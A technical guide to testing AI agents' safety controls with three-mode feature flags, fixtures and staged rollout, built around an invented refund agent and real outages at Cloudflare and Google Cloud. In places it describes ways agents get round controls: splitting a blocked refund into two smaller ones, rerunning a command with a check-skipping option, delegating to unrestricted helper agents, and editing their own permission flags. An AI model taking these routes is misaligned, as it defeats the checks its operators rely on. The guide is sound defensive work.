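# Testing an agent's safety controls with feature flags and recorded fixtures before they go live

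## Agents, safety controls, flags and fixtures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email, delete a file or pay out money. A safety control is a check outside the model that can allow, block or hold one of those actions before it takes effect. Controls can fail like any other software. They may let harmful actions through, or be so strict that the agent can't do its job and the people who depend on it look for a way around the controls. Teams therefore test a control on stored examples and recorded runs first, where it can't affect anything real, and then apply it to real actions in stages.

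In *A practical guide to building agents*, OpenAI reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model controls how a task proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots. The difference matters a lot for safety because a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have already sent a wrong payment by the time anyone notices the error.

### One turn of the loop

Take an invented example. An online shop runs a support agent that may issue refunds. A customer writes that the lamp from order number 48213 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The lamp cost $40. The agent reads the order number as an amount and proposes a refund of $48,213. The shop has one control, which refuses any refund above $100, and nothing else in its systems compares a refund with the price of the order. The turn then runs like this:

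1. The shop's program sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns a structured request with the name of the refund tool and two arguments, order 48213 and amount 48213.
3. The program reads the request and passes it to the control. No money has moved.
4. The control compares the amount with $100 and returns the verdict "block".
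5. The program skips the call to the payment system and writes a refusal in the place where the tool's result would go. Had the verdict been "allow", the program would have made the payment and recorded the receipt there.
6. The program adds that result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which may now propose $40 or write a reply to the customer.

Without the control, this is the ordinary loop described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model only outputs requests, the developer's code runs the operations, and the loop repeats for as long as the model outputs tool requests. The control acts between the request and the execution.

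Some tools leave no such gap. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the response. A control in the shop's program could log them but not stop them. Software that runs the whole loop automatically can also hide the gap. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents one such helper, and directs developers who need human approval or conditional execution to write the loop themselves.

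Checks at other points in the loop would have done little to stop the lamp refund. The customer's message is harmless, so a filter on incoming text has no reason to block it, and a filter on the agent's final reply would run after the payment. When several agents work in a chain, OpenAI's toolkit runs input checks only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. The toolkit can also run an input check alongside the agent to save time. That suits a question about homework, but a refund could be paid before the check finishes.

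### Kinds of control, and how each one takes a test

The refund limit is a fixed rule that always gives the same verdict for the same input, so one test is enough to show how it handles a given case. *Understanding Cedar policies*, Amazon Web Services' documentation for a product that checks agents' tool calls, contains a similar rule. It describes the rule as letting one named user process refunds of $500 or less, but the rule as written permits only amounts below $500. The product refuses anything that no rule permits, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500 even though the description allows it. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of mistake, but a stored $500 refund marked "allow" would expose it on the first run.

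A fixed rule gives repeatable results only if the test supplies everything the rule reads. Suppose the shop replaced its $100 limit with a better limit, the price of the order. The verdict would then also depend on the order database, so a test would have to set both the price and the amount.

Numeric limits and lists do not catch every dangerous action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. As in the refund error, the agent filled in an argument with a value that the user never gave for that purpose, but no limit on an amount would catch this one. For such cases Anthropic uses a model-based classifier, a second language model that judges the proposed action against written criteria, including whether the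 user authorised it.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) traces variation in agents' behavior to the sampling inside language models, which can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the system. The verdicts of a classifier built on a language model can vary for the same reason. One correct verdict on the $48,213 refund would show only that the classifier can block it, so the tester has to repeat the case and count how often it does.

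Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of earlier tool calls. The engineers removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A test case needs to give this classifier the same kinds of input as the live system does, because different inputs would test a different control.

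A control can also hand the decision to a person. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run stops at a sensitive call, records a pending approval instead of executing the tool, and returns a saved state. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run can resume from that state, even hours later. OpenAI's guide for builders lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a human until confidence in the agent has grown. A test with a scripted answer can check that the refund waits, that an approval releases only that refund, and that a rejection leaves the payment system untouched, but it can't check the judgement of the person who will review real requests.

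That judgement is uncertain. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop reading what they approve. The percentage alone does not prove inattention, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later Anthropic announcement, reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own testing. The engineers' earlier article was more guarded, calling the switch to auto mode's classifier arguably a step back for a user who examines every action. Both statements can be true, because they compare the classifier with different people.

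### Flags, modes and fixtures

A flag is a setting that a program reads while it runs to select a path through the code. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017), the standard account, explains that developers ship the old and new behaviour together, choose between them at run time, and can test both. Some flags are kill switches, which let operators turn a feature off in an emergency without waiting for a new release.

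A safety control needs a third setting besides on and off. In observe mode, also called shadow mode, the control runs and logs its verdict, but the program ignores it. Engineers can then see what the control would do to real traffic before they turn it on.

| Mode | Does the control run? | What happens to the $48,213 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | The shop pays it, and no verdict exists |
| Observe | Yes | The shop pays it, and the log holds the verdict "block" |
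| Enforce | Yes | The program refuses it |

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes the same arrangement in a commercial product. Each rule is either active or log-only. The product evaluates every rule on each request, but only active rules affect the decision. It also counts the requests on which a log-only rule would have changed the decision. This count is more useful than a count of matches, because a new rule that matches only requests an existing rule already refuses would not change any decisions. An operator can switch a rule between log-only and active without rewriting it.

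Tests that don't use real traffic need stored data. This data comes from trajectories, which are ordered records of the messages, tool calls and results in each agent run. Huo and colleagues treat the trajectory as the main object for testing agents because many failures appear there and not in the final answer. For example, the refund agent might well end with a polite, correct-sounding note that the money is on its way, even when the trajectory shows a failure.

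A fixture is a stored input together with the verdict that the control should give. Developers often take fixtures from trajectories. The lamp example provides one: a refund request with order 48213 and amount 48213, a recorded order price of $40, and the expected verdict "block". A second fixture should have the amount 40 and the expected verdict "allow", to catch a useless control that passes the first fixture by refusing every refund.

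### Two ways to be wrong

A miss is a dangerous action that the control allows, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops. The $100 limit produces both, even when its code has no bugs. If the agent proposes a $90 refund for the $40 lamp, the limit allows it and the shop loses $50. If another customer returns a $150 chair in good condition, the limit blocks a refund that the shop owes. Raising the limit to $200 would allow the chair refund but also let larger mistakes through, so with a limit of this kind, reducing one type of error increases the other.

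When a safety control misses a harmful action, the user can lose money or files. False blocks do harm more slowly, because they can frustrate users into turning the control off. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that disables all permission prompts. Its name includes the word "dangerously", and Anthropic lists it among the ways users avoid constant clicking. These prompts ask for approval rather than block actions, but a prompt about a harmless action interrupts the user much as a false block does. A user who disables them all also loses the few prompts about harmful actions.

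In a graver case from aviation, Korean Air Flight 801 struck the ground on its approach to Guam in 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam had a system to warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but FlightGlobal reported that controllers had turned off its audible alarm because of nuisance alerts. *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the crash by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states that the FAA itself had inhibited the system because of "reliability concerns". Investigators found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the crew's failure to check him. They counted the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor. Nobody can say whether the alarm would have saved the aircraft if false alarms had not led to its being turned off.

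The harm a false block does depends on what the program does next. Auto mode returns each denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to the user. A retry helps less with the refund limit, because no legitimate second attempt can get a $150 refund past a $100 limit, and an agent under pressure to finish might propose two refunds of $75. Anthropic's incident log records a similar case, in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

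### From fixtures to enforcement

Testing proceeds from places where an error costs nothing to places where it costs something. For the refund limit the stages are:

1. Fixtures. The team collects refund requests, decides the right verdict for each, and runs the control on them in isolation.
2. Replay. The team runs the control inside recorded agent runs, with stored answers in place of the live payment system.
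3. Observe mode on real traffic. The control judges every refund the agent proposes, and staff compare the log with what the verdicts should have been.
4. Enforcement on a part. The control's verdict takes effect for a small share of sessions. Hodgson's example of such a release starts with 1% of users.
5. Enforcement everywhere, with the flag still in place so that operators can go back.

"Before live deployment" covers two situations, and the stages fit them differently. In the first, the agent is new. It has no real traffic to observe and no history of real runs, so its fixtures have to come from trials and the team's guesses about what will go wrong. Huo and colleagues' readiness checklist addresses this case. It includes full runs in a staging environment, a copy of the real system without its consequences, and a decision on which actions need a human's approval before the first customer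 arrives. In the second situation, the agent is already at work and the control is new. The team has plenty of records and can start observing at once, but the shop still pays the $48,213 until the refund limit is enforced. A team that already knows of a costly failure may prefer to send large refunds to a person during that time. For a new agent, the same reasoning favours enforcing a crude limit from the first day and loosening it later.

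A control in observe mode is still partly live because it runs on the same machines and in the same path as real work, even though its verdict has no effect. AWS promises that a log-only rule never alters a decision, but its product evaluates those rules before responding to the caller, so a slow rule could delay the response.

In July 2019, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other sites, released a new firewall rule in "simulate" mode, their name for observe mode. The rule blocked no requests in this mode, but it still caused an outage. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that a text-matching pattern in the rule exhausted the processors that handled web traffic on the company's network worldwide, which took the service down for 27 minutes. The rule had passed its tests, which included a large collection of stored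 requests that the firewall should block and others that it should let through, but no test measured processor use.

The rule also reached every machine within seconds. Cloudflare released its other software in stages, first to a site that only employees used, then to a small group of customers, then to more. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks, and the procedure allowed this even when a rule wasn't urgent. Afterwards, Cloudflare set out to release rules in stages too, and kept instant worldwide release for active attacks.

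## Putting the control behind a flag

The refund limit is a function that takes a proposed refund and returns "allow" or "block". The flag belongs in a wrapper around this function. The wrapper controls whether the function runs and whether its result has any effect, so engineers can change the mode without editing the rule.

```
when a session starts:
    mode = read_flag("refund_limit", session_id)   # "off", "observe" or "enforce"
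    store mode with the session

when the agent proposes a refund:
    started = now()
    verdict = "not run"
    if mode != "off":
        try, for at most 200 milliseconds:
            verdict = refund_limit(refund)         # "allow" or "block"
        if that fails or runs out of time:
            verdict = "error"

    log(session_id, mode, control_version, refund, verdict, now() - started)

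    if mode == "off" or mode == "observe" or verdict == "allow":
        pay(refund)
    else:
        return a refusal to the agent
```

In enforce mode the shop pays only if the verdict is "allow". A programmer could instead write the last condition to refuse only if the mode is "enforce" and the verdict is "block", and pay in every other case. Both versions treat ordinary refunds alike, so tests with ordinary refunds won't reveal the difference. But if the function crashes, or someone types "enforced" into the flag service by mistake, the version above still refuses the $48,213 refund, while the other version pays it.

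### Why an on/off switch is not enough

With a plain on/off switch, the control can block real refunds from the first time it runs on them. Suppose the team turns on the $100 limit and learns from complaints that it blocks refunds for $150 chairs. The team can only fix this by turning the limit off, which also stops the verdicts. Staff then can't count how many refunds the limit would have blocked, or compare it with a higher limit on the same traffic. Switching to observe mode would stop the blocking but keep recording verdicts.

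A single setting with three values prevents the program from being set to obey a control that isn't running. Two switches, one for running the control and one for obeying it, could otherwise get the same effect, but they would allow this meaningless fourth combination. Someone would then have to decide what the program does in that case and test it.

### What each verdict must log

| Field | Entry for the lamp refund | What staff can't do without it |
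|---|---|---|
| Flag value | observe | Tell a refund that the control allowed from one that it only watched |
| Control version | refund limit, version 7 | Separate the verdicts of the old rule from those of the new one |
| Input | order 48213, amount 48213 | Run the case again or turn it into a fixture |
| Verdict | block | Count misses and false blocks |
| Time taken | 3 milliseconds | Notice a control that slows every refund |

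The logged input must include everything the control read. If the limit depends on the price of the order, the log must include the price at that moment, because the shop may change it later. The log must also record whether the flag value came from the live flag service, a stored copy or a built-in default. Otherwise, readers can't tell from the log when the flag service was down.

If a control is built on a language model, its version includes that model. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has a default model, but Anthropic documents a fallback for when the provider doesn't offer that model or the organisation's policy excludes it. A log that recorded only the configured model could therefore misidentify the model that made a decision.

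Changes of permission mode need their own log entries. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent manual, lists the events that Claude Code can export. One event records each permission decision and its source, and another records each change of permission mode, with the old mode, the new mode and the trigger. Events from the same user prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can collect all the events that followed from one instruction.

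Logging full inputs raises privacy concerns. Claude Code leaves prompts and tool content out of these exports by default, and Soldani warns that including them changes who may see the logs and how long the organisation may keep them. The shop can log the order number and amount without the customer's message, since the refund limit doesn't use it. A classifier that judges whether the customer asked for the refund needs the message, so its log has to include it, with tighter access.

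### When the flag service is unreachable

A program still needs a mode when it can't reach the flag service. *Feature Gates* (mgamea, 2025) describes a design for a flag system that GitLab, a maker of software-development tools, has accepted. If the central service fails, small local servers keep handing out the last signed configuration they received. If a local server also fails, the program uses the copy in its own memory. If that copy is missing or too old, the program turns every flag off.

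The last step, defaulting to off, suits product features because it hides unfinished work, but for a safety control it removes the protection, and the shop would pay the $48,213. mgamea calls this default "Fail Closed", so a team that adopts the term along with the software could easily believe that its controls stay on.

The shop can keep the stored copies and change the last step. It could always fall back to enforce, which protects against large refunds. But during a network fault, a control could then start blocking every customer's refunds before anyone had checked its verdicts on real traffic. A better default is the mode the team last approved, included in each release of the program. A machine that restarts while the flag service is down has nothing in memory, so it will use this default. The team has to update the default whenever it changes the mode, or a restart could return an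 enforced control to observe without warning.

By contrast, if a Claude Code session should start in auto mode but auto mode isn't available, it starts in Manual mode, where a person reviews most actions. The shop could similarly send refunds to staff until the flag service recovers, but this works only if staff are available to respond.

### When the control itself fails

The control can break even when the flag works. The program then either allows the action (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). The right choice depends on the worst thing the action can do.

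Suppose the shop also has a control on order lookups, and that control crashes for half an hour. If the program fails closed, the agent can't tell anyone where their parcel is. If it fails open, customers get their answers, and little can go wrong as long as the lookup tool can reach only the customer's own orders. If the tool can return any customer's address, the control may be the only thing that stops one customer from seeing another's data, so the program should fail closed even though the agent is only reading.

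For refunds, however, failing closed is safer. It delays some customers' money for half an hour, while failing open removes the limit for that time and lets anyone who learns how to crash the control, perhaps with an oddly formatted amount, remove the limit at will. The shop can ease the delay by holding refunds for a person to review. The refusal should also include the reason, that the check is down, because the agent may otherwise conclude that the amount was wrong and try others.

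Claude Code divides actions in a similar way. Most file reads and edits inside the working directory skip the classifier, so a broken classifier doesn't stop them. In auto mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs a verdict and doesn't get one, including when Anthropic's server is meant to review the action and its check times out or returns an incomplete answer. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn. If the server replies that it doesn't review the session, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests. Each of these outcomes needs a test, because careless code could confuse an unreviewed session with a missing verdict.

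A broken safety service can also take down everything that depends on it. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported that customers received overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. The company did not say whether it intended requests to fail when the filter failed. A team that chooses to fail closed should plan for outages like this one.

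### One mode for the whole session

When the team first enforces the limit on part of its traffic, the program has to pick which refunds it applies to. Picking at random for each call would be a mistake, because agents retry. Suppose the program enforces the limit on half of all calls and the agent proposes the $48,213 refund up to three times. The limit stops all three attempts with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8, so the shop pays in seven sessions out of eight. In general, if the program enforces the limit on a share *p* of calls and the agent makes up to *k* attempts, the shop pays with probability 1 − *p*^*k*. If the program instead enforces the limit on half of all sessions, the shop pays in half of the sessions like this one, however often the agent retries.

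Picking by session also makes the results easier to interpret. If the limit were enforced for only part of a session, that session would belong to neither group, and staff couldn't tell whether the limit had caused a complaint from the customer.

To choose sessions consistently, the program can use a fixed formula to turn the flag's name and the session number into a number from 0 to 99, and enforce the control if that number is below the chosen percentage. The same session then gets the same result on every machine, even when the flag service is down, and sessions already under enforcement stay under it when the team raises the percentage. For payments, it is often better to use the customer's account than the session, since a customer could otherwise open new chats until one fell outside the enforced group.

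An agent may also start helper agents, which need to run in the same mode as the session that started them. Otherwise, an agent blocked from issuing a refund could hand it to a helper that isn't under the limit. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the parent session's rules to a helper and ignores any permission mode set in the helper's own definition.

The wrapper above reads the flag once and stores the answer, so a change in the flag service affects only new sessions. This keeps each recorded run under one set of rules, but it also makes the flag useless in an emergency if a session lasts for hours. Anthropic's Claude Code had a similar limitation before version 2.1.251. When an administrator forbade auto mode, a session already in auto mode kept it until the session ended. Now the session leaves auto mode as soon as the administrator's setting arrives. The shop needs a stored value for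 ordinary rollout and a separate operator's override that the program checks at every call and logs.

If a mode can change during a session, it can change while the control is still checking a refund. When a user switches modes during a check, Claude Code discards the verdict if that check would not have run in the new mode. It then asks the user about the action, or refuses it if the new mode doesn't allow questions.

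Resumed sessions pose a similar problem, because the team may change the flag while a refund waits overnight for a person's approval. According to Soldani, resuming a Claude Code session from the terminal restores plan mode, which normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but doesn't restore the mode that skips permission checks, so the user has to choose that mode again. The shop can similarly compare the saved mode with the current one and use the stricter, unless an operator has set the override.

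### Who may change the flag

A control protects nothing if the agent can turn it off, either on its own or in response to a customer's message, a web page or a file. The same is true if any of these inputs can change the setting directly.

Claude Code faces this problem because it works in folders that strangers may have written. Two of its settings files, `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json`, sit in the project folder. Teams commonly share the first through the repository, so anyone who publishes a repository can put a value in it. Claude Code therefore doesn't let either file turn on "auto" mode or "bypassPermissions" mode, which skips permission prompts and safety checks. Either file can still set other modes, including one that approves file edits in the working directory without asking.

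The fallback after Claude Code rejects a value matters as much as the rejection. If a project file sets the mode to "bypassPermissions", the session starts in Manual mode. If it sets "auto", Claude Code uses its built-in default and ignores the mode in the user's personal settings. Soldani concludes that a repository can't opt a user into either risky mode. But the built-in default for terminal sessions has been auto since version 2.1.283, which implies that a project file that sets "auto" could move a user who had chosen Manual into auto mode. Neither Anthropic nor Soldani describes a test of this combination. The test would take a few minutes, and the combination shows how a sensible fallback can become unsafe when someone changes a default elsewhere.

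Managed settings, which an organisation installs for its users, rank above every other source of settings. Anthropic states that nothing can override them, not even a command-line option. An administrator can use them to disable auto mode or bypass mode for everyone.

Several further rules cover what the agent does once it is running. Claude Code treats its own configuration folder as a protected path, and an "allow" rule in a settings file can't approve writes to it in advance. Auto mode's default rules, as Anthropic's engineers describe them, tell the classifier to block an agent that modifies its own permission configuration. The current list also includes:

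- changing or deleting a production feature flag
- sending keystrokes to the terminal window in which Claude Code itself runs
- starting another autonomous agent with its permission checks disabled
- running a command with an option that disarms a safety guard.

The list is useful to anyone who designs a control because each item is a different way around the flag. However, a classifier enforces these rules, and it can miss violations. The shop can use a simpler safeguard by giving the agent no tool that reaches the flag service, and giving the program that runs the agent a password that can read flags but not change them. The key that selects a session's mode should come from the customer's login, never from text that the customer or the model wrote. Otherwise a message such as "I am an internal test user" might determine the mode.

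The mode shouldn't be stored in the conversation either. Claude Code's classifier applies limits that a user states in chat, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript at each check. Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

The flag also needs limits on who can change it. In GitLab's design, all developers may change flags on test systems, but only the group that owns a feature may change its flag in production. Administrators manage the roles, and a permanent log records who changed what, when and where. But the group that owns the refund agent also hears the complaints about blocked refunds, so it has a reason to turn the safety control off. The shop could let any engineer on duty make the control stricter but require a second person's approval to loosen it.

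### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage by turning off a testing tool. The company was protecting its customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used web framework. Its firewall holds the body of each request in a memory buffer while checking it, and engineers began gradually rolling out an increase in the buffer's size from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool at that moment and it had no effect on customer traffic, so they switched it off.

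The tool worked much like an observe mode. The firewall processes lists of rules, each with an action such as "block", "log" or "skip" (Cloudflare, 2025). The action "execute" runs a second list of rules. Cloudflare used an "execute" rule to run new rules on traffic and log the results before releasing the rules to customers.

To stop this, the engineers used a kill switch that they had used in several earlier incidents, and they followed its written procedure. But nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the second list. The code that collected the results then tried to read the rule's results without checking that they existed. There were none because the rule had not run, so the program stopped with an error, and customers' sites returned error pages. The bug had been in the code for many years.

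A global configuration system controlled the kill switch. It had no gradual rollout and sent changes to every server within seconds. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had its full effect by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers began to reverse the change at 09:11, and traffic had recovered by 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. All of them used a particular set of managed rules and an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request. The newer version, written in a language with stricter checks on missing values, did not fail.

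The 2019 outage began when Cloudflare put a rule into simulate mode, and this one began when the company took test rules out of use. None of these rules could block a request. The kill switch had worked on other kinds of rule, but the engineers had no evidence that it would work on this kind. Sending a single request through the older proxy, with the managed rules present and the switch applied, would have exposed the bug.

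### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Six months earlier, Google Cloud had failed because of a new check that had no flag. Ventrata's status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), reproduces Google's incident report in full. The outage had disrupted Ventrata's checkout and payment services. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the report's key passages at the time.

A system called Service Control decides whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota, the amount of a service that a customer may use. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The new code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet, so the release passed in every region without the check ever running.

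On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy that triggered the code. The policy contained blank fields by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new check tried to use a value that wasn't there, and Service Control began to crash and restart everywhere.

Google did have an off switch, which it calls a "red-button". Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The switch was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the outage began and had reached all regions within 40. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also disabled the page where Google posts incidents, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

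Google concluded that a feature flag would have caught the problem in staging. That is plausible, because a flag makes engineers turn on new code somewhere harmless first. But it isn't certain, because the code would have failed there only if it had processed a policy with blank fields. A stronger reason to use a flag is that it would have limited the damage. If the check had been active in only a few internal projects, the same bad policy couldn't have crashed Service Control for everyone.

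Flags can also cause failures. Google Cloud (2025) reported that a configuration change on 19 May 2025 mistakenly disabled a feature flag in its virtual-machine service, and that the resulting problems lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### What the two companies changed

Google said it would require flags, off by default, for all changes to critical programs, and would distribute data worldwide in steps. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published two weeks after the December outage, promised to release configuration changes gradually, as the company already did with software, and to reverse them automatically if error rates rose. Cloudflare aimed to finish by the end of March 2026. A flag service for safety controls also needs gradual release with automatic reversal, because a new flag value can change a program's behaviour as much as new code can.

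Both companies also chose to fail open more often. Google wanted Service Control to keep serving requests when one of its checks breaks. Cloudflare planned to fall back to a known good configuration or let traffic pass without a score. This is reasonable for them because a quota check that fails open for an hour allows some excess use, while one that fails closed can stop thousands of businesses. The refund limit shouldn't fail open, because that would let money out of the shop.

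Cloudflare's outages also complicate the advice on permissions, because the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in December and during a longer outage in November. In November, some customers also couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down. GitLab's design keeps the flag service separate from the main product for this reason. The shop should check that an engineer can still reach the refund flag when the agent, the order database and the usual login are all unavailable.

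### Testing every mode and every switch

These outages support testing each mode separately, as well as each switch from one mode to another. With three modes, there are six switches to test, counting both directions.

| Switch | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| Off to observe | The shop still pays the $48,213, and the log now holds the verdict "block" |
| Off to enforce | The control refuses the first large refund it meets, with no time in observe mode to load its data |
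| Observe to enforce | The same refund now gets a refusal, and no payment request leaves the program |
| Enforce to observe | The $150 chair refund goes through, and the log still holds "block" |
| Enforce to off | Refunds go through, and no later code fails because the verdict is missing |
| Observe to off | Reports and alerts that read the log can cope when verdicts stop |

Cloudflare's December failure most resembles the last row. Cloudflare's switch worked for some kinds of rule and not for others, so the tester has to repeat these checks for each kind the control contains. Some checks should change the mode while a refund is waiting for its verdict. Others should make the flag service unreachable, once with a stored copy of the mode and once without, or make the control crash or time out. Google's outage shows that the test must also confirm that the new code ran. A log entry can't prove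 this, because the wrapper writes one even when the control doesn't run. An "allow" may also come from the older rules while a new rule never executes, much as Service Control answered requests in every region without running its new check. The test therefore needs an input that only the new rule would refuse. If the team adds a check against the price of the order, a $90 refund for the $40 lamp would work, because the $100 limit allows it.

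GitLab's design requires tests to set each flag explicitly and to cover the on, off and fallback cases. Each test runs in its own temporary space, so one test can't change a flag that another depends on.

### When several flags interact

Two flags can each pass their own tests but fail when both are on. For example, the shop might have a second flag that makes the refund tool take amounts in cents. A $40 refund goes through correctly with only the limit or only the cents flag on. With both on, the limit check compares 4,000 with 100 and blocks a refund that the shop owes.

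With *n* on/off flags there are 2^*n* combinations. Ten flags give 1,024, and ten flags with three modes each give 59,049. Running a full set of fixtures on every combination soon becomes impractical.

A cheaper compromise is to test all pairs. The tester chooses a few runs such that, for any two flags, each of their four joint settings (both off, both on, and each one on alone) appears in at least one run. Six runs are enough for ten on/off flags:

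| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| B | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| C | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| D | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| E | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
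| F | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |

Every flag is off in run A, which covers "both off" for every pair. In the other five runs, each flag is on exactly three times, and no two flags are on in the same three runs. Any two flags must be on together at least once, because three and three make six and there are only five runs. Each must also be on at least once while the other is off, because their sets of three runs differ. Two three-mode flags have nine joint settings, so they need at least nine runs.

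Testing conditions in pairs can miss a fault that requires three at once. Cloudflare's December failure occurred only with the older proxy, the managed rules and the kill switch on an "execute" rule. Tests that covered every pair of these might never have combined all three. The shop should therefore also test the exact combination that customers use now, the one that the next planned change will produce, and the one that applies when every flag falls back to its default.

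### Removing old flags

Flags left in the code after they are no longer needed still add to the number of possible combinations of settings. GitLab had more than 700 active flags when mgamea wrote the design, many of them abandoned and without a clear owner. If each flag is either on or off, the number of possible combinations for 700 flags is 211 digits long.

Under GitLab's plan, each new flag gets an owner and an expiry date. The system checks for expired flags at every release and opens a task for the owner, who must remove the flag within two weeks or ask a manager for more time. Engineers remove the code themselves because GitLab considers automatic removal too risky for now. They take the flag out of the code before deleting it from the flag service. If they deleted it from the service first, the program would look up a flag that no longer exists and use the fallback value, which would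 disable any control whose fallback is off.

A safety control needs two kinds of flag, one temporary and one permanent. Once version 7 of the refund limit applies to all sessions, the team can remove the settings that choose between it and version 6 or limit it to 10% of sessions. The three-mode flag should stay as long as the control does, because operators may need it at any time. It can stop working unnoticed if nobody uses it for years, so the team should keep its tests and rerun them whenever the control gains a new kind of rule.

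## Collecting and labelling fixtures

Each fixture for the refund limit needs enough of the refund's history to show whether the shop should have paid.

### What to store

Two runs of an agent can diverge wherever it calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision, such as which of several agents should handle a customer. Engineers call these points boundaries. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool of that name that saves a record each time a run crosses a boundary. The lamp run has three crossings: the model proposes the refund, the program calls the refund tool, and the model writes its reply. The record of each one should hold:

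- the input, meaning exactly what the program sent to the model or tool
- the output that came back
- the boundary's name and a running count, so that a third refund attempt appears as `refund[3]` and a test can pick it out
- the versions of the model, the tool, the agent's prompt and the control
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which sets how much chance enters the model's choice of words.

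Chronicle stores what enters and leaves a boundary but not the work inside it. If a tool also reads a clock or a database, its output depends on a value missing from the record, so the team has to store that value too.

A team's existing traces of its agent may not contain all this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such traces, makes recording the messages to and from the model opt-in. With the default settings, a trace can show that the agent called the model without showing what the customer asked for.

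A fixture for the refund limit takes one crossing and adds the verdict:

```
fixture:    lamp-order-number
source:     incident
crossing:   refund[1]
customer:   "The lamp from order 48213 arrived broken. Please refund me."
input:      order 48213, amount 48213
lookup:     order price 40, buyer CUSTOMER_1
output:     receipt for 48213
versions:   model M-4, refund tool 3, agent prompt 12, refund limit 7 (observe)
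sampling:   temperature 0.7
expected:   block
labels:     block, block
reason:     the customer paid 40
```

People have to supply the `expected` line. If the team copied the control's past verdicts from the log, the tests would show only whether the control still makes the same decisions, including the wrong ones.

Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder that standardises the random identifiers attached to tool calls, because otherwise identical requests would look different.

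### The refund set

Five refunds make a useful first set. Each of the last three columns shows the verdicts of one possible rule, which blocks the refunds described in the column's heading.

| Refund | Order price | Right verdict | Above $100 | $100 or above | Above the order price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| $90 | $40 | block | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | block |
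| $100 | $100 | allow | allow | block (wrong) | allow |
| $101 | $100 | block | block | block | block |
| $48,213 | $40 | block | block | block | block |

The $90 refund shows that the rule itself is wrong. It should compare the refund with the price of the order. A tester who derived the expected verdicts from the rule would have labelled this refund "allow", and the fixture would have passed.

Of the five refunds, only the $100 one gets different results under "above $100" and "$100 or above". Incidents rarely include such a case, because each records a single amount, often an extreme one. Chawla and Koul found, when they deliberately altered the checks in their own test agents, that a recorded value well over a threshold can't reveal a change from > to ≥. The tester therefore has to invent amounts near the threshold. The $101 refund tests the other side of the threshold and would catch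 a limit mistyped as 1,000. A refund of $100.01 would be a stricter test, because it would also catch a program that drops the cents before comparing.

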